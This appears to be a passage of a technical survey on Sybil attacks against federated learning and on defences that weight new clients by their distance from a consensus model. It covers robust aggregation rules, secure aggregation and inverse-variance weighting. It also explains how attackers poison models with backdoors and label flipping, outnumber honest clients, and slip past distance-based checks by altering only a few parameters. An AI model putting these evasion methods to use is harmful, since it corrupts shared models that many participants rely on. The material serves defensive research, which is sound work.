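# Variance-Based Credibility Scoring of New Clients as a Defence Against Sybil Attacks in Federated Learning

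## Federated learning and the problem of fake clients

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that many participants keep to themselves. Each participant, which may be a phone, a hospital or a sensor, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting parameters to a server, which combines them. *FedPoP* (2025) names Google's phone keyboard Gboard and the prediction of COVID-19 patients' oxygen needs among the applications. Because the server never sees the data, it has to trust participants about how much data they have and whether they trained honestly. In many systems, it also has to trust that each one is a distinct participant. In a Sybil attack, an attacker exploits this by registering many fake participants.

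### One training round

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced. The participants are called clients. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the shared model $w_t$, which is simply a long list of numbers. It picks a random set $S_t$ from the $K$ registered clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ divides its data into small batches and, for each batch $b$, adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces its error:

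$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error) and $\eta$ is the step size. After one or more passes through its data, the client returns its model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ declares. (The published pseudo-code writes the sum over all $K$ clients, but only the sampled ones return a model.) Equivalently, the server adds to $w_t$ the weighted average of the clients' updates, an update being the change a client made to the model during the round.

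Averaging neural networks parameter by parameter does not obviously produce a good model. In the 2016 paper's experiments, averaging two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters gave a bad result, but averaging two that had started from the same parameters gave a model better than either. FedAvg gives clients the same starting point in each round, which also makes it meaningful to measure how far one client's model lies from the others.

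Models from honest clients still differ because the clients' datasets usually come from different distributions. Such data is called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"). In an extreme case from the 2016 experiments, a collection of handwritten digits was sorted by label and then divided among 100 clients, so that most of them had examples of only two digits.

### How identities and declared data buy influence

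Suppose the honest clients in a round declare $N$ examples in total, and an attacker controls $s$ identities that declare $m$ examples each. The attacker's share of the average is

$$\alpha = \frac{sm}{N + sm}.$$

If ten honest clients and one malicious client each declare 600 examples, the malicious client accounts for 1/11, or about 9%, of the total. The attacker can raise this share to one half by registering ten identities with 600 examples each, or by declaring 6,000 examples under a single identity. Ten identities that each declare 6,000 examples have a combined share of 91%.

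Nothing in the protocol prevents a client from declaring a false dataset size. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that, for privacy reasons, the server has neither the authority nor the means to check dataset sizes, and they build an attack that exploits only this gap. *Federated Learning* (2021), a signal-processing survey, describes the problem as specific to the federated setting, because a dishonest client can corrupt both its contribution and the way the server processes it. A server can prevent this attack by ignoring declared sizes and weighting all clients equally. An attacker with $s$ fake clients against $h$ honest ones then has a share of $s/(h+s)$, which depends only on the number of identities.

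Random sampling does not help much either. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for Android phones in which tens of thousands of devices may check in with the server in a given time window, and the server selects a few hundred. If it picks 300 out of 30,000, a lone malicious phone takes part in one round in a hundred, but an attacker with 3,000 of the 30,000 identities fills about 30 places in every round.

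A plain average puts no limit on what a client may submit, so an attacker with even a tiny share $\alpha$ can shift the average by any amount $d$. To do so, the attacker must submit models that lie $d/\alpha$ away from the honest average, and the further away they are, the easier they are to spot. Raising the share from 1/11 to one half cuts the required distance from $11d$ to $2d$, and the squared distance by a factor of about 30. Fake identities therefore help an attacker avoid detection as well as gain influence, which matters a great deal for any defence that works by measuring distance.

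### What a Sybil is

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, gave the attack its name and basic theory. Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual parties on a network, from identities, the abstractions under which they appear to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges multiple identities. His main result is that, unless a logically central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity, such attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large system can meet.

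The argument rests on four short lemmas. Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by performing a task that one of them could not perform alone, such as solving two computational puzzles at once. But a party with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can then present $\rho$ identities. If the system tests identities at different times, the number has no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one. Accepted identities could vouch for new ones, but if $q$ of them are enough to admit a newcomer, $q$ dishonest parties can admit as many fakes as they like. And unless all the honest parties do their checking during the same interval, even an attacker with minimal resources can have separate groups of them vouch for different identities, and so obtain roughly one identity for every $q$ honest parties.

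Douceur also shows that a system that tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of bad entities if each bad entity can present $g$ identities. If each attacker had ten identities, an averaging rule that withstands 30% bad submissions would withstand dishonesty in only 3% of the real participants.

He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, and federated learning usually has a central server, but his result still applies wherever the server coordinates training without verifying who controls each account. The lemma about timing is a particular problem for federated learning because clients join over weeks or months and no server tests them all at once.

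Sybils differ from independent malicious clients and compromised honest clients. Independent malicious clients are separate people with separate aims, so their number depends on how many people want to do harm. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, note that attackers who do not collude have a weaker effect. Compromised honest clients are genuine participants whose devices an attacker has taken over. They have real data and often a record of good submissions, so a check on newcomers will not catch them. The literature does not always keep these categories separate. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, allow their attacker to obtain Sybils by either creating accounts or hijacking existing ones, while Shi and colleagues use "sybil case" for colluding attackers who upload nearly identical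 updates. In the narrower sense, Sybils are clients under common control, whatever their submissions look like.

They can look very different. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, their follow-up of 2020, sort Sybil strategies along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Strategy | What the Sybils do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clones | Train on identical datasets |
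| | Act-alikes | Train on different datasets |
| | Clowns | Submit synthetic updates with no dataset behind them |
| Coordination | Uncoordinated | Act without exchanging information |
| | Swarm | Synchronise loosely, from time to time |
| | Puppets | Synchronise in every round |
| Churn | Remainers | Join and stay |
| | Churners | Join, leave and join again |

Churn most directly affects schemes that keep a score for each client, because clients that stay can build up a reputation, while those that churn can prevent the server from linking their present behaviour to their past. A 2020 paper reported no known attack or defence that used churn.

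### Poisoning, and a demonstration with two Sybils

Attackers usually use this influence to poison the shared model, submitting models or training on data chosen to damage or steer it. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model perform badly overall. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to cause one specific error without affecting the model's other behaviour, since a general drop in accuracy would reveal the attack. Two common ways to produce a targeted error are label flipping and backdoor attacks. In label flipping, the attacker trains on examples of one class labelled as another. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to the training inputs, such as a white pixel in the corner of an image, and relabels them, so that the finished model errs only when the pattern is present.

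Attackers may also alter the parameters directly instead of tampering with the data. According to Shi and colleagues, an attacker who knows all the honest updates can cancel them by submitting the opposite of their combination, and accuracy can then fall to zero. Sybils also have uses besides poisoning. In a 2020 experiment, Fung and colleagues added five Sybils to ten honest clients and kept the training from meeting its stopping condition, which wasted everyone's computing time.

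The 2018 paper opens with a small experiment that shows how few Sybils a targeted attack can need. Fung and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest clients, each holding all the examples of one digit. In each of 3,000 synchronous iterations, every client computed an update from 50 randomly chosen examples. The researchers then repeated the training with one Sybil added, and again with two, using 1s labelled as 7s for the Sybils' data. The attack success rate is the share of 1s in the test set that the final model classified as 7s.

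| Sybils beside the ten honest clients | 1s read as 7s (attack success rate) | 1s read correctly | Accuracy on the other nine digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| One | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| Two | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils out of twelve clients destroyed the model's ability to recognise a 1, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The reported explanation is that only one honest client held any 1s, so the Sybils outweighed it two to one on that digit. More generally, an attacker has to outweigh the honest clients' influence on the target class, which may be far less than their influence on the whole model.

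The attack probably succeeded mainly because mislabelled 1s outnumbered correct ones two to one, rather than because each honest client held only one digit. When every client sends a single small step per iteration, averaging the updates gives much the same result as training on all twelve datasets pooled together. At the same two-to-one ratio, an attacker targeting a class that makes up a tenth of the honest data would need about a fifth of the honest clients' total weight, however many clients share that class. In a system with a thousand equal honest clients, that would be about two hundred Sybils. The experiment dates from 2018 and is modest, with a tiny model and an undefended average. It establishes the vulnerability but does not test how well a defence would cope. The defence proposed in the same paper, FoolsGold, looks for clients whose updates are too similar to each other.

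### Where strangers can join

The threat from fake clients depends on who may become a client, and open networks are the most exposed. In the life cycle that Li and colleagues describe, a service provider publishes a learning task, interested clients bid to take part by promising data and computing power, and the provider chooses among the bids and pays rewards at the end. A dishonest bidder can exaggerate what it offers to secure a place, and the rewards are a reason to bid under several names.

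Phones fall in between. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted devices to take part anonymously, so their system can't check users' identities. Instead, it relies on Android's remote attestation, which lets a phone prove that it is a genuine device running the genuine app. In Douceur's terms, the phone's manufacturer and platform become an implicit authority. Attestation stops an attacker from simulating a thousand phones on one computer, but not from buying a thousand real ones. Bonawitz and colleagues explicitly leave aside "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model". Later work such as *VeilFL* (2026) tries to keep clients anonymous while letting the system link and identify those at fault.

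The same phone system can run secure aggregation, an encryption protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the updates. This protects privacy when clients are strangers, but, at least in its basic form, it also prevents the server from scoring their individual updates. Fung and colleagues therefore assume that no such protocol is in use. Some of the systems that *VeilFL* reviews partly address this problem because they can verify that a hidden update stays within a size limit.

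Fake clients are less of a threat to hospital consortia, which usually admit members by agreement between institutions that already know one another. An attacker can't quickly invent dozens of hospitals, so a consortium should worry more about an intruder taking over an existing member's systems. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) uses hospitals as its standard example of clients whose data are non-IID because they keep similar records on different patients. A consortium therefore also has more to lose from a defence that mistakes unusual patients for an attack.

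When unknown clients can join, the server needs a way to decide how much weight to give each one. *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (2025), which deals with clients that exchange models without a server, gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 according to its trustworthiness. With perfect weights, abnormal clients would have no influence, provided that the step size was small and the network well balanced. Real systems have to estimate the weights from what clients submit. Variance-based credibility scoring estimates them by measuring how far each new client's model is from a consensus model and giving a low credibility score to those far away. The server then weights clients by their scores and excludes those with low scores from the average.

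## The consensus model that a new client is compared with

Let $m$ be the consensus model and $d$ the number of parameters in the shared model. The variance of client $k$ is then

$$V_k = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(w_{k,j}-m_j\right)^2 = \frac{\lVert w_k-m\rVert^2}{d},$$

where $w_{k,j}$ is the $j$-th parameter of the model the client submitted. (Statisticians use "variance" for the spread of many values; here it means the distance of one model from a reference point.) The result depends on $m$ as much as on the client. A server can choose $m$ in several ways, and in most of them the newcomer's own submission helps to determine the point from which the server measures it.

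### Candidates for the reference point

The simplest choice is the previous global model, $m = w_t$, which the server sent out at the start of the round. A new client can't influence it, because it was fixed before any client submitted an update that round. But the distance from $w_t$ is the size of the client's update, so a client that returns $w_t$ without training has zero variance, while an honest client whose data contains patterns the model hasn't learned has a large variance.

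The plain mean of the round's $n$ submissions, $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$, reflects what the clients have just learned, but a newcomer can move it anywhere. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this for any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights. Sybils benefit even if they don't aim for a particular result, because their submissions pull the mean towards them. Suppose that $h$ honest clients submit nearly the same model and $s$ Sybils all submit another, at distance $D$ from it. The Sybils then lie $hD/(h+s)$ from the mean and the honest clients $sD/(h+s)$. With ten of each, both groups have the same variance. With an eleventh Sybil, the honest clients have the higher variance and look like the outliers.

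The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

$$m_j = \operatorname{med}\{w_{1,j},\dots,w_{n,j}\}.$$

A newcomer can shift it, but only as far as the next value in the sorted list, however extreme its own value is. The trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define alongside the median, discards the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values for each parameter and averages the rest:

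$$m_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x\in U_j} x,$$

where $U_j$ is the set of values that remain. An extreme newcomer doesn't enter this average, but it uses up a place among the discarded values, so an honest value that the server would otherwise have dropped stays in.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, gives every submission a score based on its nearest neighbours:

$$s(k) = \sum_{i\in \mathcal{N}_k}\lVert w_k-w_i\rVert^2.$$

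Here $\mathcal{N}_k$ contains the $n-f-2$ submissions closest to client $k$'s, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server is designed to withstand. Krum selects the submission with the lowest score, which can serve as $m$. A server could also use $s(k)$ itself as the measure of divergence, without $m$. In either case the new client has some influence, since Krum may select its submission or count it as a neighbour that lowers another client's score.

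Leaving out the distant submissions is essential because a rule that picked the submission with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would fail against two colluders. One submits something far away, which drags the mean towards it, and the other submits that displaced mean. The rule then picks the second colluder's submission, because the mean is always the point with the smallest total squared distance.

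A one-parameter example shows how differently these reference points react. Five established clients submit 1.00, 1.10, 1.20, 1.25 and 1.45, the previous global value is 0.90, and a newcomer submits either 1.20 or 7.20.

| Reference point | Newcomer submits 1.20 | Newcomer submits 7.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous global model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Median | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 1.19 | 1.25 |
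| Krum's selection ($f=1$) | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The server can also compute the reference from established clients only. It must then exclude every newcomer, not just the one it is scoring, or other new Sybils will still pull the reference towards the Sybil being scored. Some schemes don't use the clients' submissions at all and build the reference from clean data that the server holds.

### How much corruption a reference point withstands

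Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, which Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace to work by Hampel in 1968. For a sample of $n$ values, it is the smallest share $k/n$ such that someone who replaces $k$ of the values can push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, a single value is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, which tends to 0 as the sample grows. For the median it is

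$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

or about one half. The trimmed mean breaks down once the corrupted share exceeds $\beta$. Some texts count the largest share that a rule tolerates instead of the smallest that breaks it. Under that convention, as in the MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), the mean scores exactly 0 and the median just under one half.

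One half is also the highest breakdown point possible for any rule whose result shifts by the same amount when all the data shift. If half of the values cluster around one point and half around a very distant one, the rule cannot determine which half is genuine. The previous global model is not subject to this limit because it does not depend on the current submissions, so its breakdown point within a single round is effectively 1. This immunity alone does not make a rule useful, since, as Yin and colleagues point out, a server that always outputs zero is equally immune to attack and learns nothing. Over several rounds, $w_t$ is also only as trustworthy as the rule that produced it.

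Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$, which allows up to 48 malicious clients out of 100. Yang and Imam (2025) test the rule at this limit in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*. The condition ensures that every submission has some honest neighbours. An honest client's score leaves out the $f+1$ most distant of the other clients, and at least one of these is honest because at most $f$ are malicious. Even a malicious neighbour is therefore no further away than some honest client, which limits how high an honest client's score can be.

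At the limit, though, the guarantee is loose. Each of 48 identical Sybils has 50 neighbours, but 47 are copies of itself at distance zero and only three are honest. An honest client's score adds up 50 nonzero distances. By this arithmetic, the Sybils can be selected from up to about four times the typical distance between honest clients. With ten Sybils and $f$ set to 10, they would have to be within about 1.06 times that distance. The server must also choose $f$ in advance, and Yang and Imam note that the right value is rarely known in practice.

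A rule that hasn't broken down can still be biased. If 20 Sybils join 100 honest clients and all submit very high values for some parameter, the median moves to roughly the 60th percentile of the honest values, a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation if those values are normally distributed. The shift is small for one parameter, but the Sybils can shift every parameter at once. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if one assumes only that the honest updates have bounded covariance, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean exceeds the best achievable by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is a thousand for a model with a million parameters.

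Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure the remaining error with a coefficient $\kappa^*$. This is the largest possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest clients' average to those clients' mean squared distance from that average. They prove that $\kappa^*$ can be finite only if $n>2f$ and is never less than $f/(n-2f)$. Their version of Krum counts slightly more neighbours than the original, so $n>2f$ suffices for it. With 100 clients, ten malicious, the theoretical minimum is 0.125. They show that Krum's $\kappa^*$ is between 1.2 and 6.6, which slightly improves on the upper bound of 6.75 that follows from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). For MultiKrum, which averages the 90 submissions with the lowest scores, $\kappa^*$ is between 0.5 and 2.6.

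Krum does poorly here largely because it outputs a single client's model, with all that client's peculiarities. Even in favourable conditions, that model may be as far from the honest average as an ordinary honest client's model is. An average over many low-scoring submissions looks like the better reference point for the server.

The median can be a poor consensus even without an attacker, because the median and mean of skewed data can differ. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a power-law distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A client can therefore be far from the median consensus and still contribute something needed for the correct average.

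### Which distance to measure

Once the server has a reference point, it still has to decide what counts as far from it. Variance uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

$$\cos(u_k,u_m) = \frac{u_k\cdot u_m}{\lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert u_m\rVert},$$

where $u_k = w_k - w_t$ is the client's update and $u_m = m - w_t$ is the consensus update. A third option is to look at parameters one at a time, for instance by taking the largest single difference, $\max_j |w_{k,j}-m_j|$.

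Euclidean and per-coordinate distances are the same whether the server compares models or updates, since $w_t$ cancels out. For cosine similarity, the server has to compare updates, because whole models from the same round all lie close to $w_t$ and so point in almost the same direction whatever the clients did.

Suppose the consensus update is $(1,1,1,1)$. Client A submits $(3,3,3,3)$ and client B submits $(1,1,1,-2)$.

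| Measure | Client A | Client B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 4 | 3 | A |
| Variance (squared distance divided by 4) | 4 | 2.25 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.19 | B |
| Largest single difference | 2 | 3 | B |

Client A's update points in the same direction as the consensus but is three times as large. The client might be honest and have trained for longer, or it might be an attacker who scaled up the update to outweigh the others. Client B's update agrees with the consensus on three parameters and reverses the fourth. Neither ranking is correct in general, because each measure ignores something an attacker can use. Cosine similarity doesn't limit the size of an update, so a server that relies on it has to limit size separately. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*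 that FoolsGold, the defence by Fung and colleagues, uses cosine similarity to compare clients' accumulated updates with one another instead of with a consensus.

Euclidean distance gets worse at detecting large changes to a few parameters as the model grows. In the analysis by Blanchard and colleagues, an honest client's expected squared distance from the true gradient (the ideal update) is $d\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of one parameter. With a million parameters and $\sigma = 0.01$, an honest client's squared distance from the consensus is about 100 if the consensus is close to the true value. An attacker who starts from an honest model and changes ten parameters by 0.1 each, ten times the normal spread, adds only about 0.1, or 0.1%. Even if every parameter varied independently and by the same amount, honest clients' totals would differ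 from one another by more than this. Checking each parameter separately would easily catch the change, since the largest of a million normally distributed deviations is usually only about five times the spread.

If the attacker also copies the consensus in every parameter but one, it can move that one by 10, a thousand times the normal spread, and still have the same variance as an honest client. In a one-layer digit classifier, each pixel has ten weights, one per digit, so raising a single corner pixel's weight far enough makes the model predict that weight's digit whenever the pixel is lit. Attackers who only mislabel their training data have less control, because training tends to spread the change over many parameters.

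A per-coordinate consensus doesn't solve this problem if the server then sums the differences over the whole model. However, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) reports that when the coordinate-wise median is used to combine submissions, it tolerates faults that affect different clients in different parameters, whereas Krum does not. The median also needs less computation, which grows in proportion to the number of clients rather than its square, as it does for Krum, which compares every pair.

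### When the server cannot read the submissions

The server has to read individual submissions to compute any of these except the plain mean and the previous global model, and to measure a client's distance from the result. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading them. In the masking scheme that Deshmukh (2024) describes in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, every pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Three clients with updates 4, 5 and 30 might end up adding total masks of 57, −9 and −48, which sum to zero. The server receives 61, −4 and −18. It can compute the correct total of 39, but it can't tell that the third client sent the outlier, and the largest number it received came from an honest client. Real protocols draw the masks at random from a range wide enough that a masked value on its own reveals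 nothing about the update.

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) therefore conclude in *Detect & Score* that Krum and similar detection methods can't operate under secure aggregation. A robust consensus is still possible, at least if clients follow the protocol. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total (unsquared) distance to all the submissions, which withstands corruption of up to half the total weight. They approximate it through repeated secure averages, which require about three times as much communication as ordinary averaging. Each device supplies its own weight without revealing that weight or its model to the server. The server therefore gets a reference point but no scores, and a client that lies about its weight defeats the method. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that,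 without further assumptions, no procedure built from secure averages can withstand clients that cheat during the aggregation itself.

A partial remedy is to make clients prove that their hidden updates meet a condition. Deshmukh describes RoFL, a protocol by Burkhalter and colleagues in which each client sends a cryptographic commitment to its update and a zero-knowledge proof that the update's norm, or length, is below a fixed bound. The proof shows the server that this is true without revealing anything else about the update. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a type of proof whose size grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, although the time needed to create and check one grows linearly.

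Since the length of an update is the client's distance from $w_t$, RoFL amounts to a pass-or-fail variance test with the previous global model as the consensus. It stops an attacker from scaling up an update, but it can't rank the clients that pass. According to Deshmukh, norm bounds also work less well when the attacker controls many clients, as in a Sybil attack, or targets a group that is rare in the training data.

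The other remedy is to score groups. FedGT, an earlier method by Xhemrishi and colleagues, places clients in overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each. For example, suppose five clients are placed in the groups {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If the first and third groups produce bad models and the second a good one, clients 2, 4 and 5 are benign. Client 1 must be malicious because it is the only other member of the third group, while client 3 remains uncertain. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so FedGT estimates how likely each client is to be malicious instead of relying on strict elimination.

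*Detect & Score* extends FedGT over several rounds and compares it with Quality Inference, which scores the members of each group by comparing the quality of the groups' models. The experiments used 15 clients and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The results below are for five attackers. An F1 score of 1 means that the method flagged every attacker and no other client.

| Method | Reads individual models | F1, similar client data | F1, non-IID data |
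|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the global update | Yes | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| FedGT over several rounds | No | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Quality Inference over several rounds | No | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The non-IID scores varied by about 0.2 between runs, so the gap between the first two methods means little. Still, Quality Inference did well without access to individual models, which suggests that inspecting every submission helps little if the server compares it with the wrong reference. However, the group methods judge performance on a test dataset instead of distance. Distance would be a weaker signal here because averaging five models shrinks one client's squared deviation to a twenty-fifth, but shrinks the squared random differences between honest clients only to a fifth.

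These experiments also used a small, fixed set of clients that all took part in every round, as hospitals might. In a network of phones, the server would have to select clients according to the group design instead of at random, which could bias the model. Repeated testing can also weaken privacy. The groups are designed so that no combination of one round's totals reveals a single client's model. But as training converges, a client's models in consecutive rounds become nearly identical, and Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that the server may be able to combine totals from different rounds to learn more than it should.

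## How variance becomes a credibility score

After the server measures each client's variance $V_k$ around the consensus model $m$, it needs a rule to convert that variance into a weight. Most published rules build on a standard statistical result about averaging noisy measurements. "Variance" can refer to three different quantities in this setting, and rules based on different ones can behave quite differently.

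### Three quantities called variance

$V_k$ is client $k$'s mean squared distance from the consensus in one round. When the consensus is the plain mean, the spread across clients is the average of these distances, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k V_k$. This is one number per round, so it can't rank clients, but a server can look for weights that make it small.

A client's fluctuation is how much its deviation from the consensus changes from one round to the next. Write $\delta_{k,t} = w_{k,t}-m_t$ for client $k$'s deviation in round $t$, and $\bar\delta_k$ for the average of these deviations over $T$ rounds. Then

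$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_{k,t} = \frac{\lVert\bar\delta_k\rVert^2}{d} + \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\delta_{k,t}-\bar\delta_k\rVert^2.$$

The average distance is therefore a persistent offset plus the fluctuation. A Sybil that pushes the model in the same direction every round can have a large $V_k$ and hardly any fluctuation. An honest client with little data may show the opposite pattern, because its updates are noisy but centred on the right value. The server can compute only $V_k$ for a newcomer, because it needs at least two rounds to observe fluctuation.

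### Why divide by the variance

Suppose that there is an ideal model $\theta$ for the round, and that each client submits $\theta$ plus random noise. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero, has variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every parameter, and is independent across parameters and across clients. The log-likelihood of the submissions is then

$$\log L = -\sum_k\left[\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_k^2)+\frac{\lVert w_k-\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right].$$

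Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives $\sum_k (w_k-\theta)/\sigma_k^2 = 0$, so the most likely value is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_k w_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}.$$

Each client's weight is proportional to the inverse of its noise variance. For example, two clients with variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 80% and 20%, and their weighted average has a variance of 0.8. A plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the variance of 1 from using the better client alone.

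If the server instead holds $\theta$ fixed and solves for $\sigma_k^2$, the most likely value is $\lVert w_k-\theta\rVert^2/d$. This is $V_k$ with $\theta$ as the consensus, and it lets a server treat distance as a sign of unreliability. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) derives both formulas for federated learning and shows that FedAvg is a special case. If clients draw independent examples from the same distribution and submit average gradients, a client with $n_k$ examples has noise variance proportional to $1/n_k$, so the best weight is proportional to $n_k$.

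In principle, the server could estimate a newcomer's $\sigma_k^2$ from its first submission. If $d = 10^6$ parameters varied independently around a known $\theta$, the estimate would have a relative error of $\sqrt{2/d}$, or about 0.14%. The parameters of a neural network depend on one another, so the actual error is much larger.

The result also applies to truth discovery, the statisticians' name for methods that extract correct answers from many unreliable sources, such as paid workers who label images online. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019) defines a worker's fault level as the worker's expected squared distance from the truth, averaged over questions. Under the noise model above, this equals the worker's variance. In the paper's simulated example with five workers and four numerical questions, the plain mean had an error of 0.57,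 and the inverse-variance average had an error of 0.01. The inverse-variance average used the workers' true variances, which a real server doesn't know.

Independence between clients matters most here. Suppose that three clients have equal variances, but that two of them trained on the same data and submit the same model. The formula gives each client a third of the weight, so the duplicated model gets two thirds. The duplicate adds no information, and the correct weights are one half for the odd client and one half for the pair together. In general, if $\Phi$ is the matrix of covariances between clients, the most likely value is

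$$\hat\theta = \frac{X\Phi^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\Phi^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where the columns of $X$ are the submissions and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Inverse-variance weighting is correct only if $\Phi$ has zeros everywhere off its diagonal.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much error the independence assumption adds when honest clients have overlapping data. In a simulated regression task with five honest clients, plain averaging gave a prediction error of 10.17, and inverse-variance weighting reduced it to about 4.6. A version that also estimated the covariances reached 2.89. A second way of fitting the same covariance model only reached 8.75, because there are many more quantities to estimate. Sybils under common control violate independence deliberately, which is most damaging when they outnumber the honest clients.

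### One newcomer among four clients

Suppose that the model has a single parameter. Four established clients submit 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a newcomer submits 3.0. The server uses the median of all five values, 1.0, as its reference, and computes credibility as

$$c_k = \frac{1}{(w_k-1.0)^2+0.01}.$$

| Client | Submits | Squared distance | Credibility | Share of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
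| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 50 | 16.7% |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3% |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3% |
| D | 1.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 16.7% |
| Newcomer | 3.0 | 4 | 0.249 | 0.08% |

The plain mean is 1.4. The weighted mean is

$$\frac{45+100+100+55+0.748}{300.249}\approx 1.002,$$

so the score removes more than 99% of the newcomer's effect. The calculation is the same whether the newcomer is an attacker or an honest client with unusual data.

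The constant 0.01 prevents division by zero when a client matches the reference exactly, and it also sets how quickly credibility falls with distance. Here it equals the squared distance of clients A and D from the reference, so they get half the credibility of B and C. If the constant were 1, the newcomer would get 4.8% of the weight and pull the result to 1.10. A suitable value depends on how much honest clients normally differ, which varies by task and usually changes as training progresses.

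A more extreme submission can give an attacker less influence. With the original constant, a newcomer that submits 1.1 moves the weighted mean to 1.014, several times as far as one that submits 3.0 does.

### Estimating the consensus and the weights together

The example scores everyone once against a fixed reference. But the weighted mean of 1.002 is a new estimate of the consensus, and the server can use it to score everyone again. This is the basic procedure of truth discovery:

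1. Choose a starting consensus, such as the coordinate-wise median.
2. Measure every client's distance from it and convert the distances to weights.
3. Compute the weighted average of the submissions and make it the new consensus.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the consensus stops moving.

In the example, this settles at about 1.0025. Nguyen and colleagues trace the approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 jointly estimated the correct classifications of items and the error rates of the people classifying them. Nguyen and colleagues' version for federated learning, IVAR, uses the inverse-variance formula and averages each client's squared distance over the rounds in which it took part. It also sets a lower limit on the estimated variance. Without this limit, the likelihood grows indefinitely as the consensus approaches one client's submission and that client's estimated variance approaches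 zero, so a single client could dominate the average.

In the 2021 experiments, five honest clients and five attackers trained a digit classifier in a single round. Each attacker submitted a vector of random numbers. Plain averaging gave 49% accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 80% and IVAR 90%. IVAR also did well when attackers were in the majority. That result depends on the type of attack, because random vectors drawn separately satisfy the independence assumption and are far from one another as well as from the honest models. Coordinated Sybils would violate that assumption.

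Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong (2021), in *RobustFed*, use a gentler score. They start from the median and give client $k$ the reliability

$$r_k = -\log\left(\frac{D_k}{\sum_i D_i}\right),$$

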